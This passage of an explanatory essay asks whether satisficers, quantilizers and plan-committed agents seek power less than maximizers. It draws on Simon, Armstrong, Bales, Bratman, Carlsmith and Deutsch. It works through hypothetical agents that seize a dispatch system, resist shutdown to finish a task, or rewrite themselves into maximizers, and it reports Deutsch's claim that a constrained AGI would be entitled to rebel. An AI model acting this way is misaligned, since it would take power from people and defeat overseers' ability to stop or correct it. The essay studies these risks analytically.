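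An agent that cares only about its chance of success would therefore accept a risk of total failure to get from the left hallway to the right one, up to about 10 percent at the lowest threshold, 43 percent at the middle one and 66 percent at the highest. A satisficer that regards a 90 percent chance of success as good enough would take no risk at the lowest threshold. Modest aims weaken the incentive to gain options, although the orbit count doesn't reflect this, and very ambitious aims largely restore it.

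### Why the order of search matters

Simon's satisficer can violate the inequality. Suppose it always looks in room A before B, C and D. With the same four rewards and a threshold of 0.2, A is acceptable in 18 of the 24 assignments, so the agent goes left in those 18 and right in the other 6. The inequality would require it to go right in at least three times as many assignments as it goes left.

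Theorems about expected utility don't cover this agent, because its choice also depends on the order in which it considers the options. If A comes first and is good enough, improving B makes no difference. At a threshold of 0.05, the agent always goes left, so it is identical to the "stubborn" rule, Turner and Tadepalli's example of a rule that is not retargetable.

This is a real way for satisficing to reduce power-seeking, and a fairly natural one. Someone who wants a cup of coffee looks in the kitchen before thinking about buying a plantation, and usually finds some. But the protection comes from the search order, and several things can remove it:

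- The order may be random. Taking the first acceptable option in a random order is equivalent to picking at random among all the acceptable options, so the agent goes right three times in four again.
- The order may depend on the goal. An agent that starts wherever its goal makes success look most likely will look in different places when its goal changes. Relabelling the goal then relabels the search as well, and the rule can become retargetable again.
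- The large schemes may come first. An agent that looks in B before A will usually go right.
- Nothing near the front of the queue may be good enough. At a threshold of 0.8, the agent that looks in A first goes right in 18 of the 24 assignments, just as a maximizer does.

Simon's moving aspiration level makes the last problem more serious. An agent that keeps succeeding raises its standards, and Simon expected this to leave it with only one or very few satisfactory options. An agent that fails may lower its standards, or it may consider more options. In his draft, Simon suggests that more persistent organisms rely more on considering more options. A persistent satisficer with a hard task could therefore exhaust the harmless options and reach the dangerous ones.

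### Quantilizers

Another approach limits how far an agent's choices can depart from ordinary behaviour. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent called a quantilizer. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, which might reflect how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility, then draws one at random from the top few percent of the distribution.

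A quantilizer that uses the top fraction q chooses any given action at most 1/q times as often as the base distribution does, as Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows. Suppose people would carry out a certain plan for seizing control with probability one in a million. A quantilizer that draws from the top 1 percent carries it out with probability at most

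0.000001 / 0.01 = 0.0001

or one in 10,000. A maximizer would choose the plan every time if it had the highest expected utility.

The same reasoning limits the expected cost. The quantilizer multiplies each action's probability by at most 1/q, so if no action has a negative cost, it multiplies the expected cost by at most 1/q as well. If actions drawn from the base distribution cause $3 of damage on average, actions drawn from its top 1 percent cause at most $300 on average. This limit holds even if designers don't know what form the damage might take.

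However, the bound's usefulness depends on the base distribution. If plans for seizing control make up 1 percent of the base distribution and all rank at the top, a quantilizer that uses the top 1 percent will always choose one of them. Turner and Tadepalli also prove that a quantilizer obeys their inequality when its base distribution gives every option the same probability. A quantilizer's safety therefore depends on how rare dangerous plans are in its base distribution, not on its choosing less than the best.

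Small risks also add up. If an agent makes 10,000 independent choices, each with a one-in-10,000 chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63 percent. MIRI notes that standard quantilizers do badly in repeated games, or when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks where the reward was a poor stand-in for what the designer wanted. In one, the agent had to drive a car to a finish line but received reward for being further to the right. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent stayed on the right-hand hill and never finished. In another, a hopping robot received reward for leaning forward, and the learning agent leaned until it fell over. In the third, a pinball game, the learning agent trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it could bounce indefinitely.

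The quantilizers learned from human demonstrations and did what the designer wanted better than the reward-maximizing agents in all three tasks. A quantilizer using the top 1 percent did much better than simple imitation of the demonstrations in the hopping task, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. Carey also shows that the theoretical guarantee requires a limit on how far the stated reward can underestimate performance. The experiments support the claim that quantilizers exploit a bad reward less than maximizers do, but none of the tasks gave the agent a chance to seize resources or resist shutdown.

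### Would a satisficer stay a satisficer?

An agent that can rewrite itself or build other agents may not keep its original way of choosing. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), Stuart Armstrong argued that becoming a maximizer is an easy way for a satisficer to reach its target. A maximizer can expect at least as much utility as a satisficer with the same utility function, unless other agents punish it for maximizing. A satisficer with a complicated strategy for meeting its target can instead turn itself into a maximizer, which would then carry out that strategy or a better one.

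A reader of Armstrong's post gave an example in which a satisficer can succeed only by becoming a maximizer. Sally is a satisficer who wants an expected 9 paperclips, and she is about to appear on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she refuses them she gets 10.

Sally knows that she would accept the 9, since that meets her target. Her expected total is therefore 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 9 = 8.5, which is below her target. As a maximizer she would refuse the 9 and take the 10, for an expected total of 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 10 = 9. So she rewrites herself as a maximizer before the coin toss.

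Sally has this problem because she decides one step at a time. If she could commit to a whole strategy in advance, she could decide to refuse the first prize. Armstrong replied that such an agent would already behave like a maximizer in many situations. That is true when only the best strategy reaches the target, as in Sally's case. But another reader pointed out that if several strategies reach it, the agent can still choose among them by its original rule.

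Armstrong's argument shows that a satisficer will often find it acceptable to become a maximizer, which is a weaker claim than the post's title suggests. If Sally's target were 8, every strategy would meet it and she would not need to change. If the rewrite and some harmless plan would both work, her choice would depend on which one she considered first, or on chance.

But this is not very reassuring, because a single decision to become a maximizer could be permanent, and an agent that makes many decisions has many chances to make that one. A satisficer that cannot change its own code could still build a maximizer to gather resources for it, and the maximizer might keep gathering them after the satisficer had enough.

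Some readers objected that Armstrong should have applied the threshold to each outcome, not to the expected number of paperclips. As it stands, a one-in-10¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips would satisfy Sally, since its expected value is 10. If any number of paperclips above 9 counted as 9, Sally's two ways of playing would both be worth 8.5, and she would gain nothing by rewriting herself. But an agent that maximizes this capped value is still a maximizer, with a bounded utility function. It has the same reason to keep checking and protecting its paperclips as Bostrom's agent that wants exactly 32 of them.

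Quantilizing guards against building a maximizer better than satisficing does, because building one is often an effective way to satisfice but not necessarily to quantilize. If the base distribution gives building a maximizer a probability of one in a million, a quantilizer that samples from the top 1 percent of actions builds one with probability at most one in 10,000. This protection weakens if the base distribution reflects the behavior of people who build powerful optimizers for a living.

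### Aiming for a range

*Agents that don't become maximisers* (2017), a later post by Armstrong, explains why satisficers turn into maximizers more often than the reverse. A satisficer is always allowed to choose what a maximizer would, but a maximizer is not always allowed to choose what a satisficer would. To prevent the change, a design has to make some maximizing choices unacceptable. Armstrong proposes an agent that maximizes f(E(U)), a function of its expected utility, which can keep expected utility within a chosen range.

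Suppose Sally wants her expected total of paperclips to be as close as possible to 8.5. She gets exactly that if she stays as she is, but would overshoot by half a paperclip if she became a paperclip maximizer. This gives her a reason not to change, which an ordinary satisficer lacks.

Aiming at an expected value also avoids some of the problems in Bostrom's 32-paperclip example. An even chance of 0 or 17 paperclips has an expected value of 8.5, so Sally has no reason to seize resources to make the result more certain. She might still resist anyone who tried to move her expected total away from the target. She might also reach the target by destructive means, because the range restricts only how much utility she expects.

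*Not all non maximisers become maximisers* describes another exception, a "doubly-bounded satisficer" that does not turn into a maximizer, at least not directly. According to the post, the design has no direct use. But it does show that a self-modifying agent that isn't a maximizer won't necessarily become one.

Jobst Heitzig and colleagues developed a more practical version in 2024. Their agent has several measures of performance and a target region for the expected totals. In finite environments where the agent never returns to an earlier state, their algorithm guarantees that it meets a feasible target without maximizing any of the measures. Many policies can usually meet the target, so designers can add rules for choosing among them that favour cautious actions. The guarantee doesn't cover safety, which depends on those rules.

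### Must capable agents become maximizers?

A more general argument is that sufficiently capable agents will end up as maximizers whatever their designers intended, because otherwise a clever trader could exploit them, as in Omohundro's example of the three cities. The trader could do this with a money pump, a series of trades that guarantees the agent a loss. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), the philosopher Adam Bales set out the full argument and rejected each of its premises.

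The argument relies on a mathematical result called a representation theorem. If an agent's preferences satisfy four axioms, the agent behaves as if it were maximizing expected utility:

- Completeness: for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes tea at least as much as coffee and coffee at least as much as water, it likes tea at least as much as water.
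- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is good enough to beat B, and some other gamble between them is bad enough to lose to it.
- Independence: if it prefers tea to coffee, it prefers a coin toss between tea and water to a coin toss between coffee and water.

The first premise is that a clever trader could lead any agent that violates an axiom into a guaranteed loss. The second is that advanced AI systems will avoid such exploitation. Bales adds a third, that knowing a system behaves like a maximizer would help us predict what it will do.

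The first premise fails for continuity. An agent that violates this axiom might pay a penny to remove any chance of disaster, whether it is 10 percent, 0.1 percent or smaller. That may be unwise, but it isn't a certain loss, because the disaster might otherwise have happened. Bales thinks money pumps probably work against agents that violate completeness, although Elliott Thornley has argued that they don't in the case of AI. Someone could also drop continuity from the argument and use a weaker theorem, or keep it as a simplifying assumption.

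As for the second premise, Bales points out that some successful institutions are open to exploitation. Suppose a company's board decides by majority vote. Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. The board then prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, even if each member's preferences are consistent. Companies face strong competitive pressure, yet many boards still vote this way. Either money pumps are rare in practice or majority voting has benefits that outweigh the risk.

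An exploiter would have to know the agent's preferences, want to take advantage of them and have something suitable to trade. Even then, satisfying the axioms protects an agent against only one kind of exploitation. A consistent agent can still fall for a lie, give in to a threat or lose money to someone who understands the stock market better.

The danger can be limited for a satisficer. If it has 25 paperclips and needs only 9, a trader could trade it down to 9 one paperclip at a time, since it would find either side of each trade acceptable, but it would refuse to go any lower. The satisficer would still have everything it was trying to get, though a maximizer would regard losing 16 paperclips as a serious failure.

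Removing inconsistencies also has drawbacks. Calculating expected utilities over a detailed description of the world is computationally intractable, and developers could put the same effort into making a system better at something else. A system with circular preferences may also not prefer a consistent successor. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and could build a successor that prefers A to C. The successor would give something up to get A instead of C, which is a worse outcome by the original system's preferences.

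Bales accepts the weaker conclusion that competition and training will probably push AI systems closer to maximizing, especially in common situations where someone is likely to exploit them. A designer therefore has some reason to doubt that a satisficer will remain one, but the change isn't inevitable.

The third premise fails because any behaviour maximizes some utility function. Suppose an agent pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot and a third to get an apple back. Its preferences seem circular, but it might have wanted a banana first, then a carrot, then an apple, in which case it got what it wanted each time. More generally, we can give any agent a utility function that assigns a positive value to whatever it actually does and zero to everything else.

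Simon's satisficer can also be described as maximizing a utility function, but we can write that function only after we know what the agent does, so we can't use it to predict whether the agent will seek power. In the sense relevant to instrumental convergence, a goal maximizer has one fixed measure of outcomes, which is a much stronger condition than behaving as if it maximized something.

The coherence argument therefore needs a separate reason to expect utility functions that can never be fully satisfied. Bales's example is a function that assigns one unit of utility to every game of chess won, anywhere and at any time, with no upper limit. An agent with that goal could plausibly always benefit from more resources and a longer life, but the axioms of expected utility give no reason to expect that goal rather than one that a single win would satisfy.

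## Do agents that commit to plans seek less power?

A planning agent, like most people, treats its earlier decisions as settled, whereas maximizers and satisficers can start from scratch at every decision. The philosopher Michael Bratman built a theory of practical reasoning around this tendency in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), and AI researchers soon used it to design artificial agents. A planning agent that ignores most of its options might also ignore most of its opportunities to gain power.

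### Intentions and desires

A person can reasonably have conflicting desires. For example, she may want to go to two parties that she knows overlap, but she can't sensibly intend to go to both. An intention settles what she will do, whereas a desire is only one of the things she weighs when deciding.

*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) gives the example of an agent who plans to attend a meeting. Because of this plan, she has to work out how to get there on time, and she rules out anything that would make her miss it. She can also assume she will be at the meeting when she plans the rest of her day.

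A plan can do this only if it is consistent with her other plans and her beliefs, so that she could carry out all of her plans together if her beliefs were true. It must also be coherent about means, which requires her to fill in the necessary steps before it is too late to take them. And it must be stable, because a plan that she reconsiders every few minutes saves her no thought.

Plans are also partial. Someone who decides to buy a book can choose the route and the method of payment later. This saves effort and avoids needless conflicts between plans. For example, if she hasn't committed to paying for the book in cash, she can still plan to spend all her cash at lunch.

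All of this assumes that thinking takes time. The world may change while an agent deliberates, so its conclusions may be out of date by the time it reaches them. An agent with unlimited computing power could work out the best action at every instant, so it would have much less use for plans.

People don't usually decide whether to reconsider a plan. According to *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* (Cariani, 2024), Bratman regards reconsideration as mostly a matter of habit and judges the habit by its general consequences. A good habit will therefore sometimes make someone stick to a plan she would have dropped if she had thought about it.

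Some philosophers object that an intention is only a complicated bundle of beliefs and desires. Cariani replies that this hardly matters to someone designing an agent, because the designer can give intentions a special role in the agent's reasoning either way.

### The filter and its override

The design that Bratman and colleagues proposed, which later researchers called IRMA, is an early belief-desire-intention architecture. It stores the agent's beliefs, its desires, the plans it has adopted and a library of recipes for getting things done. Suppose the agent has decided to read a certain book today. Its reasoning then works like this:

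1. A means-end reasoner looks for gaps in the plan and proposes ways to fill them, such as borrowing the book from the library or buying it.
2. An opportunity analyzer watches for changes in the world and proposes options that no existing plan calls for, such as accepting a friend's invitation.
3. A compatibility filter blocks options that conflict with the agent's plans.
4. A filter override checks the options for signs that they deserve attention anyway. If a conflicting option triggers the override, the agent reconsiders the intention it conflicts with.
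5. Deliberation weighs the options that remain, and the winner becomes a new intention.

The filter has to take much less computation than deliberation to be useful, so it will make mistakes. Bratman and colleagues allow for "leaky" filters, which let some conflicting options through, and "clogged" ones, which block some compatible options.

They illustrate the override with Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie sets out to fix a faulty display by replacing its picture tube, and brings a new tube with her. What she finds on arrival varies:

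| What Rosie finds | What she does | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has turned the contrast down | Reconsiders, and turns it up | Yes, this is far cheaper than a new tube |
| The old tube is repairable, and repair is slightly better | Reconsiders, and repairs it | No, the decision takes more time than it is worth |
| The old tube is repairable but will soon fail again | Reconsiders, and replaces it as planned | No, she ends up where she started |
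| There is a spare tube on site, worse than hers | Carries on | Yes |
| The spare is slightly better, and easy to compare | Carries on | No, a quick check would have been worthwhile |
| The spare is slightly better, but comparing them would delay important jobs | Carries on | Yes |

Bratman and colleagues call Rosie cautious when she reconsiders her plan and bold when she carries on with it. No override can be right every time about when she should reconsider. Rosie will waste more time if her designer makes her more cautious and miss more opportunities if the designer makes her bolder.

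### Bold and cautious agents

Whether committing to plans helps an agent is partly an empirical question. *Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) describes a simulated world for studying it. An agent moves around a grid, avoids obstacles and scores points by pushing tiles into holes, while new holes keep appearing. The game is an abstract version of an office robot's job of delivering messages.

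Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simpler version to compare agents that differed in how often they reconsidered. A cautious agent reconsidered at every clock tick, a bold one only after finishing what it was doing, and others after a fixed number of ticks. According to Cariani, bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because they wasted no time on deliberation, and cautious agents did best when it changed very fast.

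Pollack's *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* repeated the comparison in a richer Tileworld, where the agent also had to watch its fuel and could stockpile tiles. The experiment tested 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, running each combination 51 times for 80,000 ticks. On average, the most committed agent outscored the least committed one at every rate of change. The gap was modest, and statistically significant at all but the slowest and fastest rates.

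Pollack's explanation is that an agent in a slow world has few new options to consider and plenty of time to consider them, so ignoring them helps little. As the world speeds up, the agent loses more by stopping to think and gains more from commitment. In a very fast world, the agent can complete only a few tasks, so passing up a good one does more harm. Unlike Kinny and Georgeff, Pollack found no speed at which caution worked better than commitment. The difference may come from the override in Pollack's filter, which lets even a committed agent respond to something important.

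The Tileworld experiments bear on whether competition will turn capable agents into maximizers. They suggest that an agent under time pressure can do better by not reconsidering most of its decisions. But nothing in the Tileworld resembles a decision to seek power, and a committed agent there wants points just as much as a cautious one does.

That advantage depends on thinking being slow. Pollack and Ringuette noted that a separate filter may be redundant if deliberation is extremely simple. A faster thinker has time to reopen more questions, so restraint that exists only to save time could fade as agents improve. It might not fade completely, since more capable agents will probably also take on harder problems.

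### What a plan leaves out

A planning agent looks for what its plan is missing. If it needs a book, it compares the library with the bookshop. Taking over the bookshop would also get it the book, but the agent may never consider this when easier options are available. If it did, the filter would block the takeover wherever it conflicted with something the agent already intended. Because plans are partial, the agent also leaves most of the distant future unplanned, and general-purpose resources are often most useful for a future that hasn't been planned in detail.

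Another argument for restraint is that a planner aims only at its ends and means, not at every side effect it foresees. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) gives a formal test for intention. An agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been at least as good for the agent had that outcome been guaranteed under it.

In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose the money is worth 30 to Bob, the garage is worth 20 and he doesn't care about the car:

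- Burning the garage gains him 30 − 20 = 10.
- If he would get the money anyway, leaving the garage alone gains him 30. This is more than 10, so he intended to get the money.
- If the car would be destroyed anyway, leaving the garage alone gains him 0. This is less than 10, so he did not intend to destroy the car.

An agent can also have several reasons for an action, none of them enough by itself. Alice gives to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to reduce her taxes, and would keep her money if giving brought only one of these benefits. Under the full definition, an agent therefore intends the outcomes in a smallest set that would together make the alternative just as good. Alice also gets the charity's newsletter, but it isn't in the set, so she didn't intend to get it.

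The distinction matters because agents don't work to bring about side effects. If Alice moved her car in time, Bob would not push it back. If the insurer refused to pay, he would probably look for another way to get the money. Likewise, an agent that disempowers people only as a side effect may do nothing to stop them from regaining power.

This is only slightly reassuring, since Alice still loses her car if she doesn't move it. The advantage also isn't specific to planning agents, because the test compares expected utilities and Bob could be a perfect maximizer.

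### Are instrumental goals friendlier?

Each part of a plan has to leave the other parts achievable. In *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) argue that this makes an instrumental goal much safer than a final goal, which they call "terminal".

Someone whose only terminal goal is to bake a chocolate cake doesn't care if the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done. But if she has to go out for cocoa powder before she can bake, she does care whether the oven melts while she is out. Getting the cocoa is only part of her plan, so she has reason to get it without ruining the other parts.

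Now suppose she is a chef who cares only about the long-term success of a restaurant, and a customer orders the cake. She does not know what tomorrow's customers will want, so she has reason not to waste ingredients or damage tools. She also has reason to leave the eggs where the other chefs will find them. Almost every dish needs clean plates and counter space, so she would rather keep them available for everyone. If the cake were her terminal goal, she might instead grab as much of both as she could.

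Wentworth and Lorell then argue more generally that, because many goals depend on the same few resources, an agent that avoided interfering with other agents' access to those resources would rarely get in their way, whatever their goals. They suggest building an agent whose goals are all considerate in this way, with no terminal goal above them.

One reader objected that the chefs cooperate because they all want the restaurant to succeed. The reader expected that, without a shared goal, such an agent would turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots. The reply was that the agent could do this only where it didn't interfere with other agents' plans, and would have to make the machines easy for those agents to use.

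The same reader then described two ways to stop a subgoal from doing damage. An agent can check each step against its final goal, if it has one. Or it can make only local and reversible changes, which it could do without a final goal.

The second method might well make an agent safer, but somebody has to define the restriction and build it in, because it does not follow from a goal being instrumental. The chef takes care of the plates because the restaurant needs them, and Wentworth and Lorell accept that she might be happy to harm a taxi driver in another city. The need to fit subplans together protects whatever the larger plan depends on. If people's freedom is not part of that plan, an agent that takes care to fit its subplans together can still violate that freedom.

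### What a plan demands

Someone who intends to get coffee, rather than merely wanting it, has to work out how to get it. If the café is closed, she has to find another way or give up the intention, and because intentions are stable, she won't give up at the first obstacle. Bratman's theory therefore describes an agent that keeps generating instrumental goals until it finishes or abandons its plan.

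Ward and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that fetches coffee. To succeed, it must get beans, operate the espresso machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off before it finishes. By their test, the robot intends all three steps, because it would skip any step that was certain to happen anyway.

Ward and colleagues also connect intention to an existing formal account of instrumental goals, the instrumental control incentive. An agent has this incentive if it would matter to the agent how its decision affected some variable, apart from the decision's other effects. In a causal diagram, both intention and this incentive require a path from the agent's decision, through the outcome, to something the agent values. They prove that the details of any diagram with such a path can be filled in so that the agent intends the outcome, but the path alone doesn't prove that the agent intends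 it in a particular case.

They tried a behavioural version of the test on GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. They fixed an outcome in advance and checked whether the model's behaviour changed. In one case, they told GPT-4 to get a user to say "banana" and explained that the user would do so only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 first steered the conversation towards monkeys, so it pursued a means as well as the end it was given.

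The test can also mislead. GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user claimed to already know how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that the model had intended to teach the user. A more natural explanation is that the user's claim made the request look more dangerous.

Stable intentions also affect how an agent responds to interruption. Stability in Bratman's sense concerns how readily an agent reconsiders her own plans, so it doesn't require her to stop other people from changing them. But if she intends to finish a job and somebody is about to prevent it, she has to find a way to deal with the interference or drop the plan. That gives her a reason to resist, which normally lasts only until the job is done. A maximizer that wants as many jobs done as possible, for all time, never reaches that point.

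### Power-seeking without maximization

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) makes the case for concern without assuming that AI systems maximize anything. The argument requires only agentic planning, Carlsmith's term for making and carrying out plans, based on a model of the world, in pursuit of objectives. The objectives can be complicated, short-term or changeable, and the system doesn't have to plan in every situation.

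MuZero, a program that learns a model of a game and uses it to plan its moves, is an agentic planner. A thermostat is not, and neither is a language model that writes a business plan on request, unless it chooses its words to promote some objective.

Carlsmith worries about systems that plan only if they also have two other properties. They must outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or political strategy. They must also have strategic awareness, meaning that the models they plan with represent fairly accurately what they could gain by having power over people. MuZero lacks this awareness because its models cover only games. If a system with all three properties plans in pursuit of an objective its designers did not intend, Carlsmith expects that by default it will, in at least some circumstances, seek power they did not intend it to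 have.

Carlsmith's definition covers both ongoing and episodic planning. An ongoing planner has objectives even between tasks, while an episodic planner has them only once someone gives it a task, and may plan only one action. An episodic planner can also have reason to seek power, but only if it could use the power before the task ends. In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith points out that a system with ten minutes to finish some code may not have time to hack into more computers, however useful they would be. A system that has to help a company grow for five years does have time.

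Carlsmith also concedes that the earlier work left the idea of instrumental convergence too vague. Whether an agent seeks power depends on how its best plan for doing so compares with its best alternative, not just on whether it has some incentive. He imagines an employee who could try to hack her company's payment system for $10 million, with an even chance of success. Her choice depends on how much she wants the money, how much she minds lying and stealing, how bad it would be to get caught and how happy she is in her job.

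Commitment to plans makes an agent less likely to start seeking power, but more likely to persist if it does. This follows from two of Carlsmith's conditions. First, an agent has to consider seeking power before it can choose to, and a filter can prevent that. Second, it has to carry out the plan it chooses. Taking control of anything important would probably require many steps, and stable intentions keep an agent working through a long plan.

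### One delivery, several agents

Suppose an agent has to get vaccines to a clinic by five o'clock. The depot has assigned it one van, which gives it a 0.95 chance of success. It could also break into the dispatch system and hold every other van in reserve, which would raise the chance to 0.99 but ruin the other drivers' deliveries. At two o'clock its van breaks down. It can now ask the dispatcher for a spare, with a 0.60 chance of success, or seize the dispatch system, with a 0.98 chance.

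A maximizer whose measure counts only the vaccines seizes the system in the morning, because that is worth 0.99 and using its own van is worth 0.95. If the measure also deducts 0.10 for the ruined deliveries, seizing the system is worth only 0.89, so the agent uses its van. But after the breakdown, seizing the system is worth 0.88 and asking for a spare is worth 0.60, so the agent seizes the system.

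A planning agent starts out intending to use the assigned van. That settles how it will make the delivery, so its filter blocks the takeover even if the agent would weigh options only by their chance of success. After the van breaks down, the agent's behaviour depends on its other commitments. If it also intends to leave other deliveries alone, the filter blocks the takeover again and the agent asks for a spare.

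| Agent | In the morning | After the breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizer that counts only the vaccines | Seizes the dispatch system | Already controls the vans |
| Maximizer that also counts the ruined deliveries | Uses its own van | Seizes the dispatch system |
| Planning agent with no other commitments | Uses its own van | Seizes the dispatch system |
| Planning agent committed to leaving other deliveries alone | Uses its own van | Asks for a spare |

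Planning by itself restrains an agent only while its plan is working. Once the plan fails, the agent has to look for new means, and it can choose any that are compatible with its commitments. Bratman and colleagues don't specify how deliberation works, so an agent with their architecture can behave like a maximizer whenever it still has something to decide.

The committed agent and the maximizer that counts the ruined deliveries both take the other drivers into account. The maximizer weighs the loss of their deliveries against the gain, and ruins them when the gain is large enough. The committed agent does not make that trade-off, so it accepts a 40 percent chance of failing to deliver the vaccines, which may be too high if patients urgently need them.

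The commitment also has to cover the right things. An agent that intends only to leave the other vans alone could still bribe a driver or forge an order. Carlsmith notes that a system with many routes to power can probably find one that its inhibitions allow. A filter has the same weakness, because it blocks only what conflicts with the agent's actual plans.

### When the agent reconsiders

Even a well-chosen commitment restrains an agent only until something triggers the override. Pollack and Ringuette's agent reconsiders when a new hole is worth more than its current target by a set number of points. Cariani objects that this rule is too closely tied to the Tileworld and sometimes fails even there. An agent that needs only one more point to reach its goal should notice a one-point hole nearby, but an agent following a rule about scores would ignore it. Comparing how desirable each option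 is overall would solve this, but it would take about as much work as deliberation.

Cariani instead proposes comparing particular features that the agent can assess at almost no cost, such as a hole's value or its distance. The agent reconsiders if a new option beats its current choice on any such feature by more than that feature's threshold:

feature(new option) − feature(current choice) > threshold for that feature

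In the delivery example, suppose the committed agent has settled on asking for a spare, and the chance of success is one of these features. Seizing the dispatch system would raise that chance from 0.60 to 0.98, an improvement of 0.38. If the agent's threshold is 0.5, it keeps to its plan. An otherwise identical agent with a threshold of 0.3 reopens the question and, if it then considers only the chance of success, seizes the dispatch system.

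Cariani designed this rule to make agents effective, but without changes it creates a safety problem. An agent following it reconsiders a commitment when another option seems to offer a large improvement, and seizing power often seems to offer a very large one. The temptations that the agent's commitments should protect against are therefore among the most likely to make it reconsider. A designer could protect certain commitments by setting their thresholds so high that no gain in speed or success would reopen them.

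But high thresholds could make an agent harder to stop. Suppose the manager cancels the delivery at three o'clock. Stopping conflicts with the agent's plan, so if the agent is very committed, its filter may block that option. For the agent to stop, the override would have to treat the request as a reason to reconsider, and deliberation would then have to favour stopping. It won't if the agent considers only whether the vaccines arrive. A safe planning agent therefore needs to be stubborn about some commitments and quick to give up others.

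### Planning as simulation

This approach assumes that agents choose an end before they look for means. *Plans, Planning, and Intention* (2026) challenges that assumption by drawing on model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. The agent plans by simulating sequences of actions and comparing their expected outcomes. On this view, planning is a form of deliberation in which the agent chooses its means and ends together, so intentions can't come before planning or end deliberation, though Bratman claimed they do both.

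Some of the evidence comes from two-stage experiments, where the first choice affects which options are likely to be available later. If a chooser plans by simulation, changing those probabilities or the later rewards should change the first choice, and researchers often find that it does.

If this is right, planning offers less protection than Bratman's theory suggests. In the delivery example, the agent would simulate a takeover along with other sequences of actions and choose whichever scored best. It would never settle on the assigned van first and then work out how to use it.

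However, the experiments support the claim that choosers look ahead, which Bratman need not deny. They don't show that choosers reconsider their choice after every step. Reinforcement learning even has something like a commitment, called an "option". An option bundles many small actions, such as the arm movements needed to pick up a drink, and the agent normally follows it until a stopping condition is met. An option with a strict stopping condition behaves much like a stable intention. But an agent that reruns its simulation after every movement has no settled plan for a filter to protect.

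## Does an agent that can criticize its own goals still protect them?

A planning agent can drop a plan that stops working, but it usually keeps the goal behind the plan. An open-ended problem solver can give up the goal too, which seems to weaken its reason to protect its current goals from change (goal preservation). David Deutsch argues that any machine able to think as people do would have to be open-ended in this way.

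### Objectives as ideas

In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), Deutsch follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that people guess at theories and then look for errors in them, rather than deriving them from evidence. Even imitation works like this. Someone who watches another person cut a groove in a piece of wood and gather dry kindling has to guess what each action is for before he can light a fire himself. Adjusting the probabilities of his existing guesses will not give him a new one, so Deutsch thinks the process requires creativity.

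Thinking is then a search through possible ideas, but nobody sets its objective in advance. Objectives are ideas too, and the search creates and keeps improving them.

Deutsch contrasts this with a chess engine, which looks for a line of play that leads to checkmate or, failing that, a draw. According to Deutsch, every advance in chess programs since Alan Turing's 1948 design came from confining the search more tightly to lines likely to reach that goal. A human player can also decide not to win, try for the most interesting position or invent a new game. Deutsch argues that the engine can play chess only because it can't consider any of these. An artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can think about anything people can, would need the opposite design.

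Deutsch doesn't set out a formal argument against the single-minded maximizer, but the essay implies something like this:

1. A general intelligence creates new explanations by conjecture and criticism.
2. It can do this only if no idea is closed to it.
3. Objectives are ideas like any others.
4. A general intelligence can therefore think of alternatives to any objective it has, and can criticize that objective.
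5. A single-minded maximizer has one objective that it will never give up.
6. A general intelligence is therefore not a single-minded maximizer, unless someone has crippled its thinking.

Premise 5 doesn't follow from premise 4, because what the agent can consider doesn't determine what it will do. For example, an honest person can think through the case for becoming a burglar and reject it every time.

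To complete the argument, Deutsch needs to show that a mind that never changed its objective would think badly. The essay claims that forcing someone's creativity into a single channel makes that person worse at dealing with unforeseen difficulties, and it cites prehistory as evidence. For hundreds of thousands of years people had the mental capacity to innovate but hardly ever did, which Deutsch blames on cultures that trained children to dread anything new. But those cultures suppressed new ideas of every kind, whereas a maximizer has every reason to welcome new ideas about how to achieve its fixed final aim. Prehistory is therefore weak evidence that a fixed aim would make a mind think badly.

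### As dangerous as people

Deutsch concedes that AGIs, though open-ended, could be very dangerous, "exactly as humans are". Deutsch expects some of them to be criminals, and thinks that an AGI whose makers left it unable to choose its own path would be entitled to rebel, as a slave would be. Deutsch proposes giving AGIs full human rights and raising them as members of an open society, where people have no inherent tendency to violence.

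Deutsch also seems to assume that his free-thinking AGI would want resources, as Bostrom's maximizer does. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had suggested that nobody could effectively punish a robot that can copy itself. Deutsch replies that each copy would need hardware to run on, so the AGI would have to share its possessions with its copies, and that courts could fine an AGI just as they fine people. A fine would deter an AGI only if it wanted to keep the money.

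The argument also rules out any guarantee of good behaviour. If an AGI can consider any idea, it can consider seizing power or permanently devoting itself to a single cause. Deutsch accepts that nobody could prove from an AGI's initial state, without running it, which thoughts it will never have.

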